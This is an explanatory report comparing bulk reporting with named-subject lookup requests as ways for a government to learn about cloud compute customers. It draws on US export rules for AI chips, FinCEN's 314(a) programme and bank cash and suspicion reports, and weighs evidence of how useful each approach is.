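# Government lookup requests to cloud providers compared with bulk transfer of customer data

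## Cloud customers, and two ways for a government to learn about them

A cloud provider rents out computing power over a network. The customer opens an account, picks a number of servers in one of the provider's data centres, and pays by the hour or signs a contract for months or years. US rules call the most basic product infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider supplies processors, storage and networking, and the customer installs whatever software it likes on them. With enough of these machines, an IaaS customer can train its own AI model, whereas someone who chats with an AI model on a website gets only the output of a model that another company built. People in AI policy usually call this processing power compute, and it comes mostly from specialised chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs).

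Governments first worried about rented servers because of hacking. An attacker abroad who rents a server in Ohio can work from an American IP address and abandon the server before investigators reach it. In Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, President Trump gave this tactic as the reason for directing the Commerce Department to write identity-check rules for US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers.

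Export controls added a second reason. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but companies that may not buy the chips can still rent time on them. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, and new data centres there sold computing power to Chinese companies. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled onward, but there was little need for this because renting was apparently lawful.

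The most recent concern is the AI models themselves. Training a very capable one takes a great deal of compute, so a list of the largest renters is also a rough list of who could be building such models outside the well-known laboratories. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made this case in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which proposed that the US government require compute providers to check their customers as banks do. The scheme would apply only above a compute threshold, which the government would adjust over time to keep ordinary customers out of it. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers, and the government would build up the staff to run the scheme and bring other countries into it. Egan and Heim also argued that cloud access can be controlled more precisely than chip sales, because a provider can limit how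 much compute a customer rents and cut the customer off at any time, while a seller cannot take back a chip once it has shipped.

In all three cases the provider usually knows more about the customer than the state does, and its files hold most of the identifying information that exists. An export office can learn who bought a shipment of chips and where it went, but not who logs in to them afterwards. To run its business, the provider bills each account, logs the network addresses customers connect from, and allocates the chips, so it can tell how many each account holds and for how long. However, a provider that sells through a reseller may know only the reseller, a front company can hide an account's real owner, and providers do not normally look at what their customers run.

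### Which way the information moves

A government that wants to use those files can either have the customer data sent to it or send its questions to the provider.

Under bulk reporting, a general rule requires providers to send the government records about a whole class of customers or transactions, whether or not anyone has a reason to look at a particular one. The government puts the records in a database and searches it. Under a named lookup, the government sends providers a list of subjects, and each provider searches its own records. Only providers that find a listed subject have anything to report.

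Suppose an agency learns that a small trading company in Dubai is renting GPUs for a sanctioned weapons laboratory. With bulk reporting, the agency searches for the company's name in a database that already lists every provider's customers. With a named lookup, it sends the name to, say, fifty providers. Forty-eight find nothing, two confirm that the company is a customer, and the agency follows up with those two. The agency learns nothing about the providers' other customers, but it can't start without a name.

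US banks are subject to both systems. Since 2002 they have answered requests about named people or organizations under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, and they also file millions of routine reports.

Debates about cloud customers often confuse three duties that the law can impose separately. The first is customer verification, or "know your customer" (KYC), which means finding out who a customer is and who ultimately owns it (the beneficial owner), and checking the answers. The second is to keep that data for a fixed time, including after the account closes. The third is to report the data to the government without waiting for a request. Some people who object to "KYC for the cloud" are objecting to reporting, while some who support it want only verification.

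A named lookup requires providers to collect and retain customer records, and to search them and answer when a request arrives, but it does not require routine reporting. Its usefulness depends on the quality of those records. If a provider accepts an email address and a prepaid card as proof of identity, even a careful search for the Dubai company will find nothing. If the provider deletes closed accounts after thirty days, the search will miss customers who left more than thirty days earlier. The Egan and Heim scheme has collection, retention and reporting, but limits reporting to customers who look risky. Its recommendations do not include a named lookup.

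### The 2024 proposal for IaaS providers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to write these duties into US law, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The proposal combined the 2021 order on hacking with a section of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

Most of the proposal concerned identifying customers. It would have required US IaaS providers and the foreign resellers of their services to run written customer identification programmes. For each foreign customer and beneficial owner, the provider would have collected a name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and the network addresses used to reach the account. Providers would have had to ask all customers some questions to find out which were foreign. Each provider would have kept the identity records itself, for two years after the account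 closed or the customer last used it, and certified its programme to Commerce every year.

Section 7.308 was different because customer data would have left the provider. A provider that knew of a transaction in which a foreign person could train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have included the customer's identity details and details of the training run, such as the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates and the type of chip. The Biden order had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for a model trained on a sufficiently large cluster, and Commerce was to define the technical conditions after that. In effect, the section added a threshold report, due whenever a customer passed a fixed size, to a duty to collect and keep customer data.

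The comment period closed in April 2024. Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, which removed the legal basis for section 7.308 but left the 2021 order on hacking in place. Neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal appears to have followed. A proposed rule is not binding, so US cloud providers have no general federal duty of this kind to verify their foreign customers. The proposal is still useful as a model because its identity requirements would have created the records that a named lookup searches, though it had no procedure for sending providers a list of names.

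### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The duties now in force come from export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology, put an interim final rule into effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule is binding at once, while the agency is still taking comments, and comments on this one close on 19 January 2027. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) follows an executive order in using "Super Intelligence" throughout to mean AI.

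The core of the rule is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the licence requirement by choosing not to ask.

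TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip capacity in US export rules. It is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and the aggregate is the sum for all the chips in a group. The National Law Review article calculates that an aggregate of 12 million is equivalent to 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 334 of the later B200, or 223 of the B300. That is a small data centre by current standards.

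The 2026 trigger is also set in TPP, which is a rate of computation, whereas the 2024 proposal used a total of 10^26 operations. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, and a customer using all of that capacity nonstop would need a little over four years to reach 10^26. The 2026 trigger therefore covers far smaller customers, provided they come from the listed countries. It is also easier to apply, because an operator can read the number of chips off a rental contract, while only the customer can forecast the total for a training run.

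The diligence duty falls first on whoever sells the chips. To show that it lacks knowledge, a seller must obtain information about the foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers, and be able to give this information to BIS. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use until it has resolved the doubt. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that compute also counts when an unrestricted customer uses it to train models for a restricted company, helps with such training, or supplies that company with models. An operator may therefore need to know who its customers' customers are.

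A data centre that bought its chips lawfully needs a licence if it later begins serving restricted companies above the threshold, because that change counts as a transfer. Data centres that were already doing so before publication have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one, and applying by that date is not enough.

The rule is less clear about how to count capacity towards the 12 million threshold. Capacity counts across "linked" data centres that share resources and workloads, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the rule does not clearly settle whether an operator must combine the compute it provides to separate restricted customers. The wording also appears to let a customer stay under the threshold by splitting its rentals between unconnected operators. A company that rents 700 H100s from each of three such operators is under the threshold at each one, and no operator can see the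 other two contracts.

The rule covers only exports, which matters a great deal for any comparison with banking. A chip in a data centre in Virginia has not been exported, so on the National Law Review's reading the rule does not cover compute rented from a facility inside the United States. BIS's authority over compute rented from facilities abroad is also open to argument. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules at all, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and that it had backed a bill in Congress, apparently believing it needed new powers. BIS now reads even its existing rules much more broadly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau holds that a 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in the listed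 countries has always covered data centres where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the compute, and it urges companies in breach to report themselves.

The rule also requires monthly reports, but only for certain chip shipments. A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Shipments to companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if they are reported monthly under section 743.10. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what each report must include: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. Reports are due by the first business day of the following month.

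Law firms disagree about who must file the report. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assigns the duty to the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names the exporter in the body but the US recipient in its list of key takeaways. The bureau's summary of the rule makes the exemption depend on reporting without naming the filer. The exporter is probably the filer, because the two more detailed accounts name it and the report covers information found on a seller's invoice, but the answer depends on the operative wording of section 743.10.

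Whoever files them, these reports follow chips to a buyer and would not ordinarily include a company that later rents time on those chips. Cloud customers do appear in a smaller filing. Compute used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts to show people, is exempt from the licence requirement if the supplier sends BIS certain information. According to Katten, this includes the customer, the amount of compute and the checks performed.

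For the most part, the 2026 rule requires foreign data centres to collect customer information and pass it to their chip suppliers, who must be ready to produce it for BIS. This differs from both bulk reporting to the state and a named lookup, in which the government would send cloud providers a list of names and require them to search for matches. The working American example of a named lookup is in banking, under section 314(a), and there seems to be no published proposal to extend that section to compute. Any analysis of named lookups for cloud providers therefore relies on analogy with the banks, since no such programme is in operation.

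## How a FinCEN 314(a) request works

Section 314(a) is meant for financial investigators, who often know who a suspect is but not where the suspect banks. They could subpoena the bank if they knew which one it was, but they can't subpoena every bank, because the United States has more than 9,000 banks and credit unions, plus thousands of other firms that hold or move money.

The 314(a) programme lets an investigator send a query to thousands of financial firms at once through the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports about their customers. FinCEN takes names from investigating agencies, checks the paperwork, passes the names to the firms and collects their answers.

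Suppose a Drug Enforcement Administration agent in Houston suspects the owner of a small freight company of laundering money for a cartel. She has his name, date of birth and Social Security number. She has subpoenaed the only bank she knew he used, but it held almost nothing.

### The certification and FinCEN's review

The agent starts with a written certification under 31 CFR 1010.520, the current text of which is in eCFR's *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions*. She must state that the owner is engaged in terrorist activity or money laundering, or that her agency reasonably suspects him of it "based on credible evidence". If she also names his company and his brother, the statement must be true of each of them. She must also supply enough identifiers for a bank to tell him from other people with the same name, and name someone at her agency who can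 answer firms' questions.

In money-laundering cases, the requesting agency must also certify that the matter is significant and that it could not find the information through traditional methods of investigation, according to FinCEN's *Requirement for Information Sharing Between Government Agencies and Financial Institutions* (2025). These two conditions come from FinCEN's procedures, not the text of the regulation, and do not apply to terrorism cases.

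"Significant" is a fairly loose test. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *FinCEN’s 314 Information Sharing Programs Are Useful But Need FinCEN’s Attention* (2017), the requesting agency makes the judgement itself and can point to the sums involved, a criminal organisation, links across regions or borders, the likely involvement of several agencies, or the importance of the investigation to the agency. An agency can more or less meet the last criterion by considering the case important. The second condition probably limits requests more, because it requires the agent to try ordinary subpoenas and database searches first.

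At first, only federal agencies could make requests. FinCEN's *Expansion of Special Information Sharing Procedures* (2010) opened the programme to state and local law enforcement and to certain foreign agencies. It also let FinCEN make requests, for itself or for other parts of the Treasury, with the same certification. A foreign agency qualifies only if its country gives US agencies comparable access. In practice this means the European Union, and FinCEN (2010) presented the change as an exchange in which European police could search for accounts in the United States and US federal agencies could do the same in EU member states. FinCEN required non-federal agencies to provide more in writing than federal ones, including the relevant statutes, a description of the suspected crime, an explanation of why a money-laundering case is significant and a list of the methods they had already tried.

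FinCEN's programme office then reviews the request, and no judge is involved. The auditors found that FinCEN accepted 711 of the 745 requests it received in fiscal years 2010 to 2012 and rejected the other 34 after the agencies failed to answer its questions. On these figures, the review mostly checks that the file is complete. It may be somewhat stricter, because an agency with a weak case might stop replying when FinCEN asks for more information.

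### The search

FinCEN puts the Houston agent's request in a list with other approved requests. It posts a new list on a secure website every two weeks and emails a designated contact at each firm when the list is up. It can post sooner in an emergency, according to the Federal Reserve's *Special Information Sharing Procedures to Deter Money Laundering and Terrorist Activity*. The contact downloads the list as a data file that the firm's software can read. A firm may hire an outside company to run the search, but bank examiners check that the firm has not given that company direct access to the website, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, in the manual of the FFIEC, the US bank regulators' joint council.

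The law allows FinCEN to send lists to many kinds of businesses, including pawnbrokers, travel agencies and car dealers. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal* (2025), FinCEN counted 575,873 businesses that would have to answer if asked. It sent requests to 12,839 of them in 2024. About a third of those were banks or credit unions, and nearly 15% were securities dealers or mutual funds.

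Unless the request widens the search, each firm has to look for three kinds of record:

- any account the subject holds now
- any account the subject held in the previous 12 months
- any transaction in the previous six months that did not go through an account, if the law required the firm to record it or the firm keeps it electronically

The third item covers people who use a bank without being its customers. If the freight owner walked into a bank five months ago and bought a cashier's cheque with cash, that bank has a match. The bank does not have to search the payments that went through his accounts, because the account already produces a match. If he closed a savings account eight months ago, the bank reports it, but it can ignore an account he closed fourteen months ago, even if it still has the records. The look-back windows are 12 months for closed accounts and six months for transactions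 made without an account, much shorter than the five years for which firms must keep records under the same body of law.

Unless the request specifically asks for future activity, the search covers only the past. If a suspect opens an account the day after a bank runs its search, the bank has no duty to report it. The bank also does not have to treat the list of names as a government watchlist when it opens accounts. An agent who wants to know whether a suspect has moved his money since the last search must make another request.

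Most firms run the list through software and then check the apparent matches by hand. How much checking they need to do depends heavily on the identifiers. A clerk can settle most cases at once with a full name, date of birth and Social Security number, but may have to look through several customer files and then ask the agency's contact when given a common name and an old address. When FinCEN asked for comments on the programme in 2025, six of the eight organisations that commented on it wanted requests to include as many identifiers as possible, to reduce false matches. One suggested requiring agencies to supply the same details that banks must collect from a new customer.

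### The reply

Firms have two weeks from the posting date to report a match. A firm that finds the freight owner in its records goes back to the website, ticks the box next to his name and clicks "submit". FinCEN (2025) instructs firms that find nothing not to reply.

Under the regulation, a firm with a match must report the account number, or the date and type of the transaction, together with any Social Security number, passport number, date of birth or address that the subject gave. Since the programme's early days, FinCEN has used a legal power to exempt firms from this requirement, so they only have to confirm that they have a match. FinCEN sent its first requests in November 2002, suspended the programme after complaints from users, and restarted it in February 2003. The auditors attributed the shorter reply to changes FinCEN made that year to reduce the burden on firms.

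Five of the agency representatives whom the auditors interviewed said it would help them if firms again replied with full details of a match. One explained that an agency may subpoena a bank for a suspect's account records, learn that the match was a single transaction, and then have to prepare a second subpoena. Two federal bank regulators told the auditors that the fuller reply would not burden the firms they supervise. FinCEN answered that collecting all the details had caused delay and that agencies would get them by subpoena anyway. It kept the tick box and agreed to tell firms that they may add details in a comment field.

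Firms reply only when they find a match, which keeps the work down because nearly every search finds nothing. However, the agent can't tell a bank that searched carefully from one that never opened the file. FinCEN's website logs each firm's downloads and replies, and examiners check that banks take part, but firms don't have to keep a record of each search.

Since May 2016 FinCEN has emailed matches to the agency every night, instead of holding them until the two weeks were over. The Houston agent might therefore learn within a day or two of the posting that a credit union in Laredo has reported a match. She still has no documents, no balance and probably no account number. FinCEN describes a match as "lead information only", so she needs a subpoena or another legal order to get the records, and must meet whatever standard of proof that order requires. The regulation doesn't limit her other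 powers, so she can go directly to any bank she already knows about.

Firms must keep the request confidential, and they may use the list only to reply to FinCEN, to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction, and to meet their other duties under the anti-money-laundering rules. If a bank finds the freight owner on the list, the regulation does not require it to close his account or turn him away, but it may well choose to.

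### How much agencies use it

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* records 1,065 requests from 114 agencies in the year to 30 September 2025. The requests named 6,883 subjects. FinCEN worked with 13,887 institutions, which sent back 64,259 positive responses.

Federal investigators still make most of the requests. In calendar year 2024, 782 requests came from federal investigations, 111 from state and local agencies, seven from European agencies and four from FinCEN itself. Only 58 of the 1,065 requests in fiscal 2025 concerned terrorism, although the law that created the programme was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Terrorism cases made up 22% of the cumulative total of requests in October 2012, and that share has since fallen to about 10%.

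The programme grew slowly for two decades. FinCEN processed 460 requests in fiscal 2021, 515 in 2022 and 558 in 2023, after which the number rose sharply.

| Fiscal year | Requests | Agencies | Subjects | Subjects per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 558 | 63 | 4,606 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 818 | 112 | 6,503 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 1,065 | 114 | 6,883 | 6.5 |

By 23 June 2026 the total since 2002 had reached 9,091, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026). That was 1,143 more than a year earlier. The journal later reported 9,403 for 15 September.

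FinCEN attributes the jump to replacing paper forms with electronic filing in mid-2023 and to training and reaching out to more agencies. If that is right, agencies were not filing many cases that met the test because the form was a nuisance. Agencies may also be reading "significant" more broadly now. FinCEN has not published rejection figures for these years, so it is hard to say how much of the growth comes from each.

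In 2025, institutions returned 64,259 positive responses on 6,883 subjects, or about nine per subject. If all 13,887 institutions searched for every subject, they ran about 95.6 million searches, and roughly one in 1,500 (0.067%) produced a match.

The assumption matters because the regulation lets FinCEN send a request to only some firms, which would mean fewer searches and a higher true rate. But the rate passes 0.1% only if FinCEN sent the average subject's details to fewer than about 9,300 firms, two-thirds of the total. FinCEN's estimate for federal requests in 2024 is between 0.07% and 0.08%, from 58,700 matches in 78.6 million searches. That estimate is not an independent check, because multiplying FinCEN's figures for requests, subjects per request and firms gives the same 78.6 million. It also counts each alias as a separate subject.

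The number of matches per subject probably varies widely around the average of nine. FinCEN has not published how many subjects produced no match, or how many produced fifty. The matches are concentrated in relatively few firms. In fiscal years 2010 to 2012, about 2,400 of the more than 22,000 institutions in the programme reported any match. NAFCU, a trade association for credit unions, wrote in a blog post that it had heard from many members that had never had one.

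Matches per subject have also risen. The October fact sheet from FinCEN (2012) listed 18,872 subjects and 117,020 positive matches since the programme began, or 6.2 per subject. Suspects may now hold accounts at more firms, since anyone can open one on a phone in a few minutes. Or looser software searches may be matching more people who only share a suspect's name, in which case the increase would be worthless to investigators. The published totals fit both explanations.

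### Does it lead to arrests?

FinCEN's best-known claim for the programme is that 95% of requests have contributed to arrests or indictments. The bureau made this claim in a fact sheet (FinCEN, 2020) and had already been making it some years earlier, when the total had only just passed 3,500 requests (Pasquali, *As FinCEN Claims Data-Exchange Program Success, Industry Remains Skeptical*).

The 2020 fact sheet describes its figures as averages from the feedback that agencies sent in, but does not give the share of agencies that sent any. Response rates in earlier documents are low. In October 2012 FinCEN had feedback on 43% of requests. The auditors found that by August 2013 FinCEN had received feedback on only 165 (33%) of the 503 requests it processed from October 2009 to December 2011.

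A response rate that low leaves the true share very uncertain. Suppose 95% of the 165 requests with feedback, or 157 of the 503 total, contributed to an arrest or indictment. The true share would be 31% if none of the other 338 contributed and 98% if all of them did. The 95% claim is about a later period, and the response rate may have improved by then, but FinCEN would need to publish the new rate for anyone to narrow the range.

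Agencies that reply are probably not typical either, because an agent whose case ended in an indictment has more to report, and more reason to want the programme to continue, than one whose suspect vanished. But FinCEN used to ask for feedback 12 to 18 months after the request, when many investigations were still running, so some agents who answered "no" may have made arrests later. In 2016 it began waiting at least 18 months.

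The reported figure has also varied widely between editions of the fact sheet. It was 55% in the edition quoted by the NAFCU post and 74% in the October 2012 edition. Both figures come from a revised form that combined arrests and indictments into one answer. Under the older form, 47% of the requests with feedback had contributed to arrests and 54% to indictments. The rise to 95% may reflect a real improvement, or a change in who replied or how FinCEN calculated the figure.

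The auditors also objected to the survey question itself, which asked whether any newly discovered accounts or transactions had helped to obtain "a complaint, indictment, or arrest", and then, "If yes, how many?" An agent could take this to mean the number of accounts or the number of arrests, and FinCEN told the auditors that it recorded whatever number it received. The auditors concluded that answers to such a question "cannot be considered reliable and conclusive". The ambiguity affects the "how many" more than the "yes", so a percentage that counts only yes answers could still be reliable. FinCEN said in 2016 that it had clarified the questions.

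Even a perfect survey would leave it unclear how much a request "contributed" to an indictment. One agency told the auditors that it is hard to credit an indictment to the programme, because several sources of information usually feed into one. Every subject is also someone whom an agency already suspects on credible evidence, in a case it considers important, and many of them would have been arrested without any search. To measure what the programme adds, FinCEN would have to compare these subjects with similar suspects whose names it did not send out, and it does not appear to have published such a comparison. Agencies must try other methods before making a request, which helps a little, because an account that turns up after a real effort to find it is more likely to be new to them. But the only evidence of that effort is the agency's own certification.

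FinCEN's 2012 fact sheet implies an average of 66 positive matches per request. Agencies that sent feedback reported averages of 7.8 new accounts, 17.7 new transactions and 6.9 follow-up steps with firms per request. If their requests drew a typical number of matches, more than half of those matches turned up nothing new, because the investigator already knew about the account, the match was a namesake, or nobody pursued it.

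In its early years FinCEN also published raw counts. It reported that by August 2005 there had been 21,517 positive matches, and agencies had reported 1,054 grand jury subpoenas, 77 arrests, 72 indictments and 10 convictions. The counts omit agencies that sent no feedback, and they cover only two and a half years, a short time for a money-laundering prosecution. They still show roughly how many matches there were for each arrest, which a percentage of requests does not.

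The September 2025 fact sheet gives no figures on arrests or indictments. It omits the 95% claim and the averages for new accounts, and FinCEN has not said why it dropped them. FinCEN's review of fiscal 2025 reports that 14 of the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for its annual awards had used 314(a). Agencies nominate cases that show the value of banks' routine reports, so the 37 are a poor sample of financial investigations in general. At most, the figure shows that the lookup plays a part in some of the best cases and that most of them succeeded without it.

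The auditors interviewed six federal agencies, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, and all six said the programme's information was very helpful. They also said that firms almost always answered on time, and many found the answers accurate apart from some matches to people with the same name. These six agencies had sent 79% of all requests in the period, so the auditors heard from the heaviest users and not from any agency that had tried the programme once and given up. Requests have doubled since 2023, which also suggests that agencies find the programme useful. This is weak evidence, however, because an agency has to do little more than fill in a form, while the firms do most of the work. An investigator therefore has reason to send a request even if the chance of a useful answer is small.

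Searches that find nothing are the least understood. If no firm reports a match for the freight owner, he may have no accounts, or he may bank under his wife's name, through a company the agent doesn't know about, or at a firm that is not on FinCEN's distribution list. A bank's software may also have missed him because of a misspelling. In its 2025 notice, FinCEN asked firms what proportion of their apparent matches turn out to be the wrong person and whether their software ever misses the right one. One commenter replied that false matches are frequent but did not supply enough data for FinCEN to check. After 23 years of searches, FinCEN still seems to have no reliable figure for either kind of error.

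## What routine bulk reporting gives a government

The Houston agent had to try other methods before she could ask FinCEN to send out the freight owner's name. One was a search of FinCEN's database, which holds the reports that banks and other businesses file about their customers without being asked. FinCEN says about 335,000 firms and other filers send it reports. In fiscal 2025 it received 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity. Most of the rest were declarations of foreign bank accounts.

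### The cash report

A firm must file a currency transaction report, or cash report, when a customer pays in, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash in one day. This is a threshold report, so the firm must file it even if it doesn't suspect the customer of anything. Banks and credit unions file more than four-fifths of these reports, and casinos and money transmitters file most of the rest.

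According to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a bank usually starts a report when a teller or the bank's software notices that a customer's cash has passed $10,000. Staff then check the identity of the person at the counter, collect details about them and anyone else they are acting for, and send the form to FinCEN electronically.

The bank also has to add up smaller sums. If the freight owner pays in $6,000 at one branch in the morning and his driver pays $5,500 into the same account at another branch that afternoon, the bank must report $11,500 once it knows that both deposits are for the same customer. It does not have to add deposits at other banks, which it can't see.

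The form has 57 fields. Firms must fill in some of them, such as the name, address and identity number of each person involved. Others, such as telephone number, occupation and gender, are optional, but FinCEN expects a firm to complete them if it has the information. Firms gave a gender on 77% of the forms they filed in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, but GAO estimates that about 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use that field.

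Banks may stop reporting on some customers, including government bodies, companies listed on the main stock exchanges and certain established businesses. Large banks told GAO that they seldom do so, because documenting an exemption takes more time than filing the reports. Among reports that give an industry, grocery shops, restaurants and gas stations therefore appear most often.

The cash reporting threshold has stayed at $10,000 since 1972, when that amount had the same buying power as about $72,880 in 2023. If the threshold had risen with prices, firms would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports in every year from 2014 to 2023.

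### The suspicion report

A suspicious activity report, or suspicion report, depends on the firm's judgement. A bank must file one on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the transaction:

- involves money from illegal activity, or is meant to disguise such money
- is designed to evade the reporting rules
- has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation
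- uses the bank to help commit a crime

In a suspicion report, the bank identifies the customer and describes what it saw. An investigator learns from a cash report that someone moved $14,000 in cash on a certain day. A suspicion report also includes the bank employee's reasons for thinking something was wrong.

The two reports work together. If the freight owner pays in $9,000 on each of five days in a row, no cash report is due, but the bank may well suspect that he is splitting the money to avoid one. Splitting deposits for that purpose, known as structuring, is itself a federal crime. In fiscal 2023, firms filed more than 575,000 suspicion reports about attempts to stay under the cash threshold, about one in eight of all suspicion reports that year. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said criminals know about the cash report and change their behaviour to avoid it, which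 makes them easier to catch in other ways. A count of how often investigators open cash reports would not measure this benefit.

Transaction size matters much less for suspicion reports than for cash reports. In 2020 GAO cited a FinCEN analysis estimating that doubling both dollar thresholds would have cut the number of cash reports banks filed in 2018 by 65%, but the number of suspicion reports by only 21%.

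### Who can search the reports

FinCEN stores both kinds of report in one database. Once an agency signs an agreement with FinCEN, its authorised staff can search the whole database through a secure website. In fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies had this access. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* puts the number of authorised people at over 12,000. Police forces without an agreement can ask FinCEN or a coordinating agency in their state to search on their behalf.

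Some federal agencies can also download the data into their own systems and combine it with their own files. Nine had permission to do this in March 2023, including the FBI, the border agencies and criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency. Of more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025, 61.38 million took place in agencies' own systems and 2.52 million on FinCEN's website.

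Agencies submitted 6,883 subjects to FinCEN under section 314(a) that year. The two figures measure different things, because an agency can probably produce thousands of searches at once by running a long list of names through its system. Even so, investigators are far more likely to search data the government already holds than to ask FinCEN to query the banks.

Downloading also weakens FinCEN's control over how long the data is kept. Since June 2024, FinCEN's website has shown cash reports only from the current year and the previous ten. The FBI and Customs and Border Protection told GAO they kept their copies indefinitely. FinCEN does not track how agencies use what they download, though each agency must keep a log.

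### How much of it investigators use

The clearest figures on results come from the IRS's criminal investigators. According to FinCEN, 11.7% of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 began with one of these reports. Of those investigations, 89.3% began with a suspicion report and 9.2% with a cash report. Cash reports therefore started only about 1% of all investigations, although firms file more than four of them for every suspicion report. So a suspicion report was about 43 times as likely as a cash report to start a case. This ratio covers a single agency and is rough, since some of the reports behind the 2025 cases will date from earlier years. But the IRS unit opens more cash reports than any other agency, so the yield elsewhere is unlikely to be much higher.

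The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting system, points out that the share of IRS cases starting from reports has fallen four years in a row. FinCEN's defenders would cite the much larger share of cases, 88.6% of those opened in 2025, in which the main subject appeared in at least one report. The chief of IRS Criminal Investigation, quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*, calls the reports "essential puzzle pieces".

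The 88.6% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a report may turn up in an investigation without helping it. Cash reports in fiscal 2023 covered nearly 11 million business customers, and people who run cash businesses are more likely than most people both to appear in those reports and to be investigated over their taxes.

GAO tried to measure use directly by counting how many cash reports investigators had opened or downloaded. Firms filed more than 167 million in fiscal 2014 to 2023, and by the end of that period law enforcement had accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's website. GAO could fully include access through agencies' own systems only for 2023, when investigators accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports through the website and those systems combined.

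These counts miss some use of the reports and include reports that users may not have read. An investigator can read the main fields on FinCEN's results page without opening the report, so GAO's count misses some use. The IRS system records access whenever someone loads a page that includes cash-report data, whether or not they read it, and users of FinCEN's website can download 5,000 reports at a time.

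Investigators open some reports years after filing, which also makes a low rate less damning, but the share opened grows slowly. Investigators had accessed 5.7% of cash reports through the website within three years of filing and 6.6% within five. For reports filed in 2014, the only ones GAO could follow for nine years, the share was 7.6%. At that pace, more than nine in ten reports will never be opened on the website.

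But an archive can be worth having even if its users open very little of it, because nobody knows in advance which records they will need. Suppose the freight owner paid $14,000 in cash into a bank in El Paso six years ago and closed the account a year later. A 314(a) search would miss the account, because firms only look for accounts that were open in the past 12 months. The cash report is still in FinCEN's database, and it normally includes the account number, which a 314(a) reply usually lacks. The agent can subpoena the bank and, if it still has the records, find out where the money went when the owner closed the account.

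The harder question is how much an investigator would lose if the government collected less. GAO surveyed the 327 law enforcement agencies that could search the reports directly, and 60% replied. It estimates that 91% of them considered cash reports important to their work, but most also said they could have managed without them:

| Alternative to cash reports | Agencies that could have used it | Agencies that could have used it about as efficiently |
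|---|---|---|
| Bank records | 91% | 51% |
| Suspicion reports (other than structuring) | 90% | 64% |
| Section 314(a) requests | 66% | 25% |
| Tax records | 63% | 26% |

The 314(a) row comes closest to a direct comparison of the two systems by people who have used both. Two-thirds thought a named lookup could replace a cash report, but only a quarter thought it would be as efficient. Agencies were answering a hypothetical question about a service that costs them very little, so they had reason to understate the alternatives. They also wanted to keep the existing reports, and an estimated 76% thought a higher cash-reporting threshold would hurt their work.

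GAO concluded that FinCEN could cut the number of cash reports without making them less useful, and FinCEN agreed with GAO's recommendations. However, FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to change firms' compliance programmes would not change the two reports themselves, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026).

### Stock markets: from requests to bulk data

US securities regulators used to rely on requests, found them too slow, and built one of the largest bulk reporting systems in the world. They have since returned to requests for some of the information they need.

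For decades the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the exchanges sent brokers questionnaires about trades, called "blue sheets" after the color of the paper. An electronic version replaced the paper forms in the late 1980s, but the regulator still had to ask brokers for the data. A request typically names a security and a period, and brokers return the matching trades and identify the customers behind them. A 314(a) request, by contrast, starts from a person.

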